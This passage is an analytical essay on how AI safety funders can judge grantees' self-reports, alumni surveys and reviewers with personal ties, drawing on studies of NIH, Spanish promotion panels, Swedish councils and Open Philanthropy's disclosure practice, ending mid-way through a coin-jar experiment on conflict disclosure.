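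A grantee who admits failure to one funder can normally try another. Suppose a researcher applies to five funders, each of which has an independent 50 per cent chance of saying yes. Her chance of getting at least one grant is 97 per cent. If she tells one funder that her last project failed, and its chance of saying yes drops to 10 per cent, her overall chance falls only to 94 per cent. If all five hear about the failure and react the same way, it falls to 41 per cent.

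The second case is becoming more realistic. Lightcone Commons shares applications and almost all evaluations with funders, and it has imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and another site. A frank remark to one funder can therefore reach the rest, unless an evaluator limits who sees it. Shared records make it harder for grantees to tell different funders different stories, but they also make it riskier to tell funders anything unflattering.

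Funders could offset this by visibly rewarding candour. Nils Krauss received an ACX grant to study how the brain represents precision. After a year he rated his progress 1 out of 10, because finishing his PhD had taken too long and he had not started. He later found that the project needed more work than Alexander could realistically fund, so he switched to something else and returned the money. Alexander publicly thanked him for his honesty, which may help Krauss with other funders but is a small reward for giving back a grant.

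Mowshowitz had a similar experience with the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules. He hoped such cities would allow medical trials that rich countries forbid, and he made it fairly obvious on a call what he wanted to hear. The institute's staff told him they didn't do that. He admired the answer, but it removed his main reason for funding them.

### Two ratings for every World Bank project

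To find out how much grantees exaggerate, a funder needs a second opinion on the same work. The World Bank, which lends to governments for development, gets one for every completed project. The project's team first rates the project in a completion report. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group then rates the project again using the same criteria, and separately judges the quality of the team's report, including its evidence and internal consistency. The group completed 307 of these reviews in the 2025 financial year.

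By comparing self-ratings with validated ratings, the Bank can measure the average inflation and how much it varies, and so judge how well subtracting the average from self-ratings would work. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024) tracks ten years of results mainly through the validated ratings, so the Bank's overall picture of performance doesn't depend on such a correction.

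The second rating is only partly independent, because reviewers work from their desks, using the team's report and an interview with its last leader. They can catch a rating that the evidence doesn't support, but they may miss a problem that both the report and the leader leave out. Close agreement between the two ratings could therefore mean that the team was honest, or that the reviewer saw only what the team chose to show. Some projects get a full evaluation, whose rating replaces the one from the desk review, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *World Bank Project Ratings*.

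An AI safety fund could test on a small scale how far grantees' self-ratings differ from outside ratings. It could ask each grantee to rate their own project and have an outsider rate a random sample of those projects. Sempere's study had no self-ratings to compare with its outside ratings, and ACX Grants has collected only self-ratings.

### Self-ratings at ACX Grants

ACX Grants supports projects in many fields, including AI safety. After a year, Alexander asked his first group of grantees to rate their progress from 1 to 10, where 5 meant about as well as expected. The average was 6.5. Of the 33 ratings he published, 24 were above 5 and only five were below it.

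In *ACX Grants Project Updates*, Alexander offered three explanations: that grantees might have underestimated their chances when they applied, that they might have been exaggerating their progress to look good, or that things might really have gone better than expected. He had some evidence for the last, because the FTX Future Fund started giving away large sums soon after his grants, and several of his grantees received much bigger grants from it. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. If he had asked applicants for a forecast, he could at least have checked whether they had been too modest.

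Some ratings are hard to interpret. A team building teaching software found that its original plan probably wouldn't work, and rated itself 5. A grantee who, with Alexander's approval, gave his project lower priority so he could do better-funded work rated himself 6. These may be honest answers to a vague question, since one person could be rating the original project and another how their career was going.

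Three grantees rated their projects 10. By 2025, one project, a deworming drug, had reached mid-stage clinical trials. Another, which made software for checking the design of drug trials, had achieved a huge speedup, but its founders then left for AI safety research. The team behind the third, a biosecurity centre at Stanford, thought it had gone well but asked Alexander to keep the details private. So three years later, an outsider could confirm only part of what those top marks implied.

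The 2025 follow-up also shows that treating silence as failure is risky. Of 73 projects from two rounds, 17 are listed with no update or response received. Alexander could find nothing online about two of those. But he named another silent grantee, the Good Science Project, which campaigns for better federal science funding, among his most impressive grants. Many grantees told him that his request had gone to their spam folder.

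Alexander's lobbying and advocacy grantees had impressed him most, but he wondered whether lobbyists were just better than scientists at sounding successful. Many of the scientists had published papers, but he couldn't tell whether the papers had changed anything. One company sent a technical account of its attempts to turn ordinary cells into eggs or sperm. The only evaluator he trusted to understand it had recently started a competing company, so he could only hope the results were good.

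Alexander also observed that applicants who wrote well usually turned out to be good bets, though he called the observation self-serving. Good writing may well go with clear thinking, but he learned about most of the outcomes from updates the grantees wrote, so good writers had an advantage both when he chose the grants and when he judged their results.

### An assessment that the grantee paid for

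AI Safety Camp brings people interested in AI safety together with a research mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* from Arb Research. In it, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin tried to count the researchers who would not have entered the field without the camp. When a reader asked what it had cost, Arb gave no figure.

Arb surveyed participants from all the camps and got 24 replies, a response rate of about 10 per cent. Because people with strong feelings are more likely to answer a survey, Holton and Yagudin also followed the careers of 101 people from three of the camps, all held online. They looked for people who had first published on AI after the camp, leaving out work that came directly from their camp project, and then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. These methods gave very different answers.

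| Who counts as a new researcher | Share of participants | Cost per new researcher |
|---|---|---|
| First published on AI after the camp | 21 of 101 (20.8%) | $3,000–14,000 |
| The same, without earlier research experience | 8 of 101 (7.9%) | $8,000–38,000 |
| Called the camp pivotal, among those who replied | 4 of 24 (16.7%) | $4,000–18,000 |
| Called the camp pivotal, among all participants | 4 of 249 (1.6%) | $37,000–187,000 |

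The costs in the table combine each share with the assessment's assumptions of 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. Arb Research itself settled on a conversion rate of 5 to 10 per cent, which gives $6,000 to $60,000 per researcher, and put the two middle estimates, $12,000 and $30,000, in its summary. AI Safety Camp quoted that narrower range as a preliminary result in a fundraising appeal, where the organisers also warned that their personal savings were running out.

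The 1.6 per cent figure is probably too low, because it assumes that the camp was pivotal for nobody who ignored the survey. The 7.9 per cent figure, which Arb trusted most, depends on Holton and Yagudin's reading of eight people's careers. Even if they judged all eight correctly, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent by chance alone. A change after the camp also doesn't show that the camp caused it. Participants were already interested in AI safety, as the assessment acknowledges, and some would have started publishing anyway. Holton and Yagudin also did not try to judge the quality of the research, so someone who wrote one weak paper counts as much as someone who founded a new line of work.

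Arb Research added a note on the Effective Altruism Forum about its conflicts of interest. Its directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp and had friends in its community. Holton carried out the investigation independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose career the camp had changed, and the number he found surprised him.

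Leech was also one of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, and the assessment presents him as typical of the researchers the camp produced. Without his answer, the share calling it pivotal would fall from 4 in 24 to 3 in 23, or 13 per cent. (The assessment counts four such respondents in one place and five in another.) This doesn't make the assessment dishonest, since it disclosed who had paid for it and published an estimate that was very unflattering to the client. But it partly reflects the views of the camp's alumni, so it is not fully independent of the camp.

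### What alumni surveys leave out

Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI Safety Talent Programmes Work?* (2026) covers 17 programmes that train people for careers in AI safety. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to the field, used AI to search for the programmes' published results and then checked every figure herself. None of the programmes had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Two had published response rates for the surveys behind their claims. Only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

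MATS, a large research fellowship that pairs people with mentors, suggested in a reply that the camp got an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to. If so, the lack of outside assessments elsewhere doesn't indicate poor results. Missing response rates are more suspicious, because a programme that runs a survey knows how many people answered and could say so in one sentence. Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies here, so readers can reasonably assume that an unpublished response rate is low.

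MATS did publish the response rate for one alumni survey, which was 46 per cent. Of those who replied, 78 per cent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The figure for all alumni would be 36 per cent if everyone who didn't reply would have said no, and 90 per cent if they would all have said yes. It is even harder to interpret because it combines "possibly" with "probably". In the same survey, 10 per cent said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 per cent said by one to six months. Thomas-Walters pointed to a less flattering result, that 30 per cent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have found another way into the field.

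A later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. According to an unsigned analysis of the survey, successful alumni were more likely to reply, and the results are an upper bound on the programme's impact. The analysis counts all 18 respondents from the newest cohort in its table as working at a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced AI, and 94 per cent of them as working at an AI safety organisation. The two categories must overlap a great deal, so the 94 per cent figure depends heavily on what counts as a safety organisation.

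The same analysis concludes that alumni credited skills less often than connections and credentials. This holds only if one adds together the mentions of résumés, professional connections and references from mentors, which total 75. The most common single answer was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger résumé with 30. The difference matters because a fellowship that teaches skills adds to what the field can do, while one that mainly improves résumés may just help its alumni beat other candidates to the same jobs.

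Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have entered it anyway and the employer could not have hired someone equally good. Suppose 80 of 100 alumni work in AI safety, 60 of them would have done so regardless, and half of the other 20 took jobs that equally good people would have filled. The programme can truthfully advertise an 80 per cent placement rate, but it has added only ten people to the field. Alumni can shed some light on whether they needed the programme, but only employers can say who else they would have hired.

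Looking people up avoids the problem of low response rates, but it can't answer either question. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* used more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships and found that about 80 per cent of alumni were still working in AI safety. Clay later said he judged this by eye, without a formal definition. He also found that over 10 per cent of fellows went on to another fellowship, so two programmes can claim the same person, and they can also claim the same organisation. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, would not exist without it, while AI Safety Camp includes two of Apollo's founders in its list of alumni jobs. Both programmes may have been necessary, but a funder who adds up their claims will count Apollo twice.

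Thomas-Walters suggests comparing people who were barely accepted with people who were barely rejected, since the two groups should be similar. Programmes already have the application scores, and a researcher could look up who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months later without sending a survey. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort. Some 600 reached the last stage and about 120 received offers, which leaves hundreds of serious candidates for comparison. One cohort would still be too small, because reliably detecting a difference between 80 and 70 per cent would require roughly 290 people in each group. Many rejected applicants will also have joined another programme, which would make MATS look less useful than it is.

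One commenter wanted MATS to go further and choose at random among its best applicants. MATS objected that there may be only a few years left before AI matches human abilities, and that even slightly weaker fellows would be a serious loss. This objection doesn't apply to looking up people MATS has already turned down. The same commenter also worried that a programme could study its past applicants privately and release the data only if it liked the result. To prevent that, the programme would have to publish its plan and commit to releasing the result before anyone looked up where the rejected applicants had gone.

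## Whether close ties bring better information or favouritism

If our researcher's housemate understands probes, he can probably judge her work more accurately than a stranger could, but he will probably also judge it more kindly. Whether a fund should listen to him depends on which effect is larger. Economists and sociologists have tried to measure both effects among scientists who review each other's grants and promotions.

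### When a biased insider is still more accurate

Suppose an applicant's project is worth 6 points out of 10. An outsider's scores are right on average but have a variance of 1, so they typically miss by about a point. The scores of an insider who knows her have a variance of only 0.25, but he adds b points because he likes her. Mean squared error, the average squared gap between a score and the true value, equals the variance plus the square of the bias. It is 1 for the outsider and 0.25 + b² for the insider, so the insider is more accurate as long as b is below about 0.87. His error is 0.5 if he adds half a point and 2.5 if he adds a point and a half.

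As with inflated reports, a fund can subtract a bias that is the same for every friend, but not one that varies between friends. If he adds nothing for one friend and 2 points for another, subtracting the average still leaves an error of 1.25, which is larger than the outsider's.

A fund with enough time can ask both the insider and the outsider. Suppose the insider's bias varies just enough that, after the fund subtracts the average bias, his error is 1, the same as the outsider's. If their mistakes are unrelated, the average of their two scores has an error of 0.5. Even if the insider's error were 4, giving his score a fifth of the weight would bring the combined error down to 0.8. But the fund would need a rough idea of how biased he is, and the outsider would have to score the project before hearing the insider praise it.

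In practice, outside reviewers' scores are often very noisy. Jerrim and de Vries (2019) analysed 15,000 reviews of 4,000 social science grant proposals and found a correlation of only 0.2 between different reviewers' scores. If each score combines a signal that all reviewers share with an error specific to one reviewer, the errors account for four-fifths of the variation. A funder would then need to average four reviewers' scores for the shared signal to make up half of the variation. Choosing reviewers differently may not help much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors they tested, including reviewers' experience and expertise, had small effects on how much reviewers agreed.

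An insider with real knowledge therefore has plenty of room to do better than the usual reviewer, even if he is somewhat biased.

### Reviewers who know the work

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li estimated both effects at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of about 30 working scientists score grant applications. Li counted a reviewer as tied to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

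Li also needed to know how good the applications were, including the rejected ones. Scientists often apply for these grants with research that is nearly finished, and publish it whether or not they get the money. She therefore looked for papers each applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, and counted how often other scientists later cited them. These papers came out too soon for the grant to have paid for them.

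Good scientists get cited more, so applicants whom reviewers had cited might succeed more often simply because they are better scientists. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have more influence, partly because each gives the initial assessment of eight to ten applications, while a temporary member does one or two. The applicants looked almost identical in other respects.

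Each extra permanent committee member who had cited an applicant's work raised her chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4 per cent. About 0.5 points of that was bias, unrelated to the application's quality. But committees were over 50 per cent more responsive to quality when a permanent member knew the applicant's work. A reviewer from a weak applicant's own area could therefore lower her chance of funding, because that reviewer was better able to see the weakness.

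Li then estimated what would have happened if the committees had ignored these ties. About 2,500 of the 93,558 applications in her data would have had a different result, and the funded research would have produced 2 to 3 per cent fewer citations and publications. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), she concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

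This gives some support to Karnofsky and Habryka, who argued that a funder loses information by excluding people close to the work. But the loss was small, and it was about as small for high-impact publications as for publications in general. If insiders were especially good at recognising rare successes, one would expect ignoring them to cost more among the most successful papers. (A highly cited paper is admittedly a much more ordinary success than the contraceptive pill.)

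The NIH also already barred applicants' co-authors, advisers and colleagues from both the discussion and the vote. Li was therefore measuring the value of reviewers who knew an applicant's work, after the rules had removed many of those who knew the applicant well. Her results are a good argument for consulting a probe specialist who has cited our researcher's papers, but they provide very little evidence about consulting the housemate.

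Her measure of quality may also overrate insiders. A reviewer who has cited an applicant before is likely to do so again, and those later citations count as evidence that the reviewer chose well. One reviewer's citations make little difference in a field as large as biomedicine, but in a very small field the reviewers and their friends could supply a large share of the total.

Differences between committees mattered more than ties. An application one standard deviation better than another had a 6.3 per cent higher chance of funding at the median committee and a 13.3 per cent higher chance at the 75th-percentile committee. In the bottom quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to be funded, perhaps because those committees favoured something else, such as newcomers. Ignoring ties would have lowered the median from 6.3 to 4.7 per cent. A funder might therefore gain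 more by finding out which of its judges are good than by adjusting its conflict rules.

### Advisers, colleagues and thesis examiners

Between 2002 and 2006, Spain unintentionally ran something close to an experiment on personal ties. Candidates for associate or full professor had to pass a national exam judged by seven academics, whom officials chose at random. By law, evaluators were supposed to step down if they had a very close personal connection to a candidate, but hardly any did. Of 832 professors drawn to judge their own former doctoral students, 22 resigned.

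In *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012) studied 967 of these exams, with more than 31,000 applications. The lottery let them compare candidates who were equally likely to have a friend on the committee, only some of whom got one. On average, about 11 per cent of candidates succeeded.

| Evaluator's tie to the candidate | Increase in the candidate's chance of promotion | Later research by those promoted, compared with others promoted |
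|---|---|---|
| Thesis adviser or co-author | 9 percentage points (78%) | Weaker |
| Colleague from the same university | 4 percentage points (35%) | Weaker |
| Weak tie, such as having examined the candidate's thesis | 2 percentage points (19%) | Stronger, though the evidence is borderline |

Having an adviser or co-author on the committee helped about as much as being one standard deviation above average in publications, citations, students supervised and thesis committees all at once. An indirect link, such as having had the same adviser, made no detectable difference.

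Candidates promoted by their advisers had weaker research records than other promoted candidates, both before the exam and in the five years after it. If the advisers had seen promise that others missed, these candidates should have done well afterwards. Advisers may have known about other virtues, such as a willingness to help colleagues, but Zinovyeva and Bagues thought this unlikely to explain such a large advantage, because evaluators had said in a survey that publications mattered most.

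Evaluators with weak ties to candidates seem to have used real information about them. The effect was clearest among candidates for associate professor, where each additional weak tie was associated with an improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation in later research. Those candidates were younger and had shorter records, so private knowledge could add more. Many applicants for small safety grants are also young and have short records. Zinovyeva and Bagues kept the distinction between strong and weak ties in the published version, *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (2015). They concluded that bias outweighs information for advisers, colleagues and co-authors, but that weaker links may improve selection.

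The earlier calculation suggests why. A thesis examiner has read the candidate's work closely, which removes much of the noise, and may have little personal stake in what happens to her. An adviser knows even more, but that extra knowledge can remove only the remaining noise, while his bias can keep growing as the tie gets closer.

Candidates in small disciplines could expect an average of 0.14 strong ties (advisers or co-authors) on their committee, compared with 0.09 in larger disciplines, and each tie helped them more. Evaluators with strong research records overrated their connections about as much as the others did, so choosing eminent judges would not have solved the problem.

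### Favour without better information

Even distant ties may bias reviewers without making them better informed. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub (2026), in *Homophily in grant evaluations*, analysed 37,073 applications to the European Research Council, each with several reviews. Reviewers who shared the applicant's country of work or citizenship gave higher scores than those who shared neither, and the difference was largest for those who shared both. They tested whether these reviewers knew more or had the same taste in research as the applicants, and concluded that neither was a likely explanation.

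A Spanish thesis examiner had at least read the candidate's thesis, while a compatriot may have read none of the candidate's work. This suggests that a safety fund should ask what a judge has read or seen of an applicant's work, because two people who attend the same parties in Berkeley may like each other without knowing much about each other's research.

Some evidence suggests that people who know a topic well are stricter when they don't know whose work they are reading. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers whose own work was closer to the applicant's gave harsher scores. At the NIH, where reviewers saw names, applicants from a reviewer's own area had an advantage. The two settings differ in other ways, but the contrast is consistent with some of the leniency coming from knowing the applicant.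 A fund could hide applicants' names for a first reading, but in alignment research, anyone who had seen our researcher's pilot graph at a workshop would recognise it.

Referees chosen by applicants are another source of favouritism. The Australian Research Council let applicants nominate some of their own assessors, while its panels chose others. Across 2,330 proposals with at least one assessor of each kind, the applicants' nominees gave substantially higher ratings in all nine discipline panels. Their ratings also agreed less with those of other assessors and with the council's final verdict. Assessors who were nominated by an applicant on one proposal and chosen by a panel on another gave inflated ratings only when an applicant had nominated them.

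This result makes it hard to blame a few generous assessors. Being nominated may have made assessors feel they owed the applicant a favour, or applicants may have known which assessors already liked their work. Either explanation could also apply to the two co-authors our researcher picked as references. The fund manager would probably learn more from the supervisor the researcher left out, although the supervisor might have a grudge.

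### Favour that survives recusal

Recusal may fail to remove bias if the remaining judges want to please their absent colleague. Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, found signs of this at the Swedish Medical Research Council. After a court ruled that reviewers' scores were public documents, they obtained the scores for the 114 people who applied for the council's postdoctoral fellowships in 1995.

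The council did not let reviewers score applicants they were tied to. Even so, the remaining, supposedly neutral reviewers gave applicants with a tie to someone on the committee 0.22 points more for scientific competence, on a scale from 0 to 4, than they gave applicants without ties who were of the same sex and had equally strong publications. Wennerås and Wold converted this advantage into impact points. Each paper earns points equal to its journal's impact factor, a measure of how often papers in that journal get cited. An applicant without ties needed 67 more points to get the same competence score, and the average applicant had 40 in total.

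The estimate is rough. The confidence interval runs from 29 to 105 points, and only about 14 of the applicants had ties.

Hällsten and Sandström later studied medical applications to the Swedish Research Council in 2004. They no longer found a disadvantage for women, which in 1995 had been as large as the tie bonus, but still found a disadvantage for men without the right contacts. They argued that sending conflicted members out of the room was not enough.

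Two officials from the council replied in Läkartidningen (2009), a Swedish medical journal. They wrote that reviewers had set their scores long before the meeting, without knowing whether anyone else had declared a conflict, so nobody's departure from the room could have influenced the scores. The council's own check found that applications with a declared conflict got higher scores in 2007, but not in 2006. The officials also suggested that colleagues of leading scientists might write better proposals than their publications would predict.

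The point about timing is not decisive, because reviewers in a small country often know who works with whom without any declaration. The point about better proposals is harder to answer, because neither Swedish analysis had anything like Spain's lottery, and Wennerås and Wold compared applicants only on past publications, not on their later work. Their finding is best treated as a warning that favouritism can persist even when reviewers with ties recuse themselves, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

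By 2009 the Swedish Research Council was doing more than recusing reviewers with conflicts of interest. Since 2006 it had barred anyone who applied for a medical project grant from reviewing such grants that year. A fifth of its reviewers now came from abroad, mostly from neighbouring Nordic countries. It rejected a proposal from Hällsten and Sandström to put non-researchers in charge of the process.

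Recusal may be less effective at preventing favouritism in a safety fund with five managers than in a large council. If the housemate withdraws from the decision on our researcher's grant, the other four still know that he lives with her and would be pleased if she got it. They will also need his goodwill when their own friends apply.

### How far the results apply to safety funds

Safety funders have to deal with ties between partners, close friends and housemates, some of which are closer than the tie between an adviser and a former student. Spain's system is therefore the nearest match, of those described here, for their hardest cases, and its evidence on close ties is unfavourable. But Spanish evaluators lost little when a weak candidate was promoted. Zinovyeva and Bagues contrast them with the editors of leading economics journals, who gain when their journal publishes good work and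 who, according to earlier research, used their connections to colleagues to find papers that became influential.

Fund managers could resemble either the editors or the professors. They usually care strongly about the fund's purpose, which gives them a reason to choose well. But they rarely find out whether a grant worked, so even conscientious managers get little feedback to correct their judgement. I expect this concern to reduce deliberate favours more than it reduces wishful thinking about a friend.

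The case for keeping insiders is stronger when a fund has few judges. An NIH committee that loses one reviewer still has about 29 others. If a safety fund's only alternative is someone who knows nothing about probes, that person's scores might have a variance of 4 instead of 1. The insider would then be more accurate even if he added 1.9 points for friendship. Habryka's defence of conflicted managers assumes something like this. A fund can make the assumption less likely to hold by paying a competent outsider for a day's reading.

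Quality is also harder to measure in alignment research. Citations are a poor measure of the quality of private research, training programmes and policy campaigns. A fund that used them would tend to reward whatever the existing network reads.

All these studies also leave out people who never applied. Suppose 100 people could do good work on probes, and 20 of them know someone at the fund. Fifteen of those 20 apply, as do 20 of the other 80, and the fund accepts 40 per cent of each group. The equal success rates look fair, but 30 per cent of the connected researchers get money and only 10 per cent of the unconnected ones do. A higher success rate among connected applicants wouldn't prove favouritism, because a friend at the fund may talk them out of sending weak applications.

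Expected bias can also keep people away. Love's *When the Experts Are Biased* quotes Li asking whether a researcher who thinks reviewers are biased against her field would put as much effort into her research or her application. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li added that a student from a minority or a rural institution might decide not to enter a field that looks clubby. Her estimate that ties improved the NIH's choices by a few per cent doesn't include people who stay away for this reason.

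### Evidence from safety funders themselves

No safety funder appears to have published success rates for connected and unconnected applicants. There are no systematic data on whether connections help people get safety grants or whether connected grantees do better work.

The evidence is mostly testimony. Kagan recalled that busy managers at the Long-Term Future Fund favoured applicants they already knew. Mowshowitz thought that reputations and relationships within effective altruism strongly influenced the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 round, in which most of the money went to organisations that openly identified with the movement. He also praised the other recommenders for taking the job seriously. These organisations' share of the money is hard to interpret without knowing their share of the applicants. If they submitted four-fifths of the good applications, for example, a majority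 of the money could be less than they deserved.

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs: Redwood Research*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Redwood, an alignment lab, had produced too little for the money it received, and objected to its close ties with Open Philanthropy, its main funder. Even if the criticism of the research was right, one disappointing grant to a well-connected lab would not establish favouritism, since hits-based funders expect most grants to disappoint. A test for favouritism would compare Redwood with unconnected labs that looked equally promising when they applied for funding, but outsiders seldom know which labs applied.

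Habryka trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement more in fields where its staff were socially embedded. In 2020 he planned to have the Long-Term Future Fund disclose ties for a while, then let donors and others say whether those ties had led to bad grants. This might have exposed some clear mistakes, but it could not have shown how often applicants without ties lost out to applicants with them, because the fund did not publish its rejections.

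Funders already hold records that would allow a better test. In the S-process, several recommenders evaluate the same project numerically. A researcher could compare the evaluations from recommenders who knew the applicant with those from recommenders who did not, as Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub did with reviewers in Europe. According to Mowshowitz, recommenders are chosen partly by chance, so whether an applicant knows one of them is also partly luck, as it was in Spain.

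The main obstacle is the small number of applicants. A study would need about 250 applicants with ties and 250 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage as large as a Spanish adviser's, which raised success from 11 to 20 per cent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had a little over 200 applications in total after filtering, so the researcher would have to combine several rounds.

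The Long-Term Future Fund's archive is more promising. The fund received 878 applications in one year, and in its early years managers described their conflicts of interest in the voting spreadsheet. An outside researcher with confidential access could reconstruct many other ties from co-authorships and past employers, and could look up what rejected applicants did next. To find out whether the managers' friends deserved their grants, she would also need people to grade the finished work without knowing who had supported it.

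## Whether disclosing a conflict does any good

A funder that keeps a conflicted person involved can at least disclose the conflict. Open Philanthropy did so in March 2017, when it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) states that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, its executive director. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

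OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Before recommending the grant, Open Philanthropy visited OpenAI's office, talked to its leaders, and consulted other AI laboratories, safety organisations and its own technical advisers. It relied largely on its advisers' views in deciding that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted the kind of organisation it wanted to be close to. It did not say which advisers it had relied on, what part Karnofsky played in the decision, or whether anyone had recused themselves.

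A reader therefore knows to be cautious but not how cautious. The ties of the two advisers from OpenAI matter a great deal if Open Philanthropy relied mainly on them, but hardly at all if they only confirmed what several outsiders had already said. Open Philanthropy wrote that explaining its full thinking on the grant's size would be "prohibitively difficult", so a reader could not check the reasoning to find out which was the case.

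The relationships were also part of the case for the grant. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and thought that existing informal relationships with OpenAI's staff would help the two organisations talk productively. Such relationships can make an overseer better informed but also more forgiving.

### Why Open Philanthropy stopped publishing ties

In August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures and removed most of the earlier ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that the organization's views had changed about what information was important to share, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed in order to understand a grant, including the OpenAI disclosure.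 Investigators still had to tell the people who approved grants about any relevant relationship.

The privacy argument is stronger for some grants than for others. A junior investigator who once shared a flat with the recipient of a small grant has a good claim to privacy. Outsiders have a more legitimate interest in an executive director's ties to the recipient of $30 million. Open Philanthropy kept the option of publishing a tie when it thinks this would help other donors, so it can treat such cases differently.

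In the 2020 debate over Habryka's draft policy, one critic wrote that the change had made them trust Open Philanthropy significantly less, and that they now had to assume "a significant chance any given decision was unfairly biased". The critic also thought that Open Philanthropy's general reasons for sharing less, such as the complexity of the issues and the risk of helping hostile people, had little to do with conflicts of interest. Disclosing that two people live together, for example, takes only a sentence.

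How much suspicion this justifies depends on how common the ties are. Suppose a close tie raises the chance that a grant was a mistake from 20 to 50 per cent. If one grant in ten involves a tie and readers can't tell which, they should put the chance at 23 per cent for every grant, only slightly above the 20 per cent for a grant without ties. If half the grants involve ties, the chance is 35 per cent. A funder could publish the share of its grants that involve ties without naming anybody.

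The critic compared Open Philanthropy, whose few donors could ask questions privately, to a private company, and the Long-Term Future Fund to a publicly listed one, which has to disclose much more. This is a good argument about what each funder owes its donors, but it applies less to applicants, or to other funders who follow a large foundation's lead, since neither group can ask to see the files.

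Habryka wanted to copy Open Philanthropy's reluctance to make people withdraw, but not its silence about their conflicts. He thought people with conflicts should be able to vote if the conflicts were published. Vollmer preferred recusal and thought disclosure was more complicated because it interferes with people's privacy. EA Funds later made recusal the default, so a manager with a conflict doesn't vote and the public need not be told about the manager's private life. Open Philanthropy may let the person stay involved and also keep the relationship private, which requires the most trust from outsiders.

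### Naming intimate relationships

The 2020 dispute was partly about whether Habryka's draft should mention sex and drug-taking so plainly. One commenter pointed out that other organisations might cover the same things with a phrase like "important social relationships", so the one fund that spelled them out would look like the only place where they happened, and its donors would be no better informed. Another compared vaguer wording to a lawyer's suit. The suit has no bearing on the law, but clients reasonably wonder about a lawyer who turns up without one.

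Habryka replied that professional language often helps people avoid accountability. When someone suggested replacing "romantic and/or sexual" with "intimate", he worried that the word was too broad to apply. Another participant argued that if some donors read the policy and decided not to give, disclosure would have served its purpose. Someone replied that donors should react to what a policy requires, not to its wording. Habryka was open to splitting the document in two and putting the more detailed part on the forum, which would address most of these objections.

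The dispute about publishing a particular person's relationships is harder to resolve. One commenter thought that a fund should perhaps never publish past romances. Some people might not apply for fear of seeing their private lives online, and others might feel they had to agree to publication to get the money, then regret it. If our researcher had briefly dated one of the managers, she might have to choose between $80,000 and her privacy. The manager would lose some privacy too, but his income wouldn't be at stake.

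A commenter suggested letting applicants ask for a particular manager's recusal, either at the start or after seeing the proposed statement. The fund kept recusals private, so nobody outside would learn of the relationship. Habryka thought the natural time to ask was when the fund showed a grantee its draft write-up. She could then request changes or a new vote without that manager. This protects her privacy, but she could lose the grant if he was the only manager who understood her work. She would also have to raise the subject with people who had just decided to fund her.

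A confidential register of ties, like the one Australia's public service keeps in case someone raises a concern, is a compromise. Applicants have less to fear from it than from a public page, so the fund can ask about a wider range of ties. But an outsider who doesn't know a tie exists is unlikely to raise a concern about it. The fund could publish yearly totals of declared ties, recusals and exceptions, and let an outside auditor compare some entries with the grants. In a very small fund, even totals could identify someone, so the fund might have to combine several years.

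### Coin jars and house prices

Disclosure corrects bias only if listeners know how much to adjust and the person disclosing doesn't become more biased in response. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full design and results.

The experiment had 147 student participants. Advisers closely examined six jars of money, which held $18.16 on average, and wrote down a suggested value for each. Estimators read one adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and estimators in only one of these groups saw a note in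 large bold type disclosing this.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

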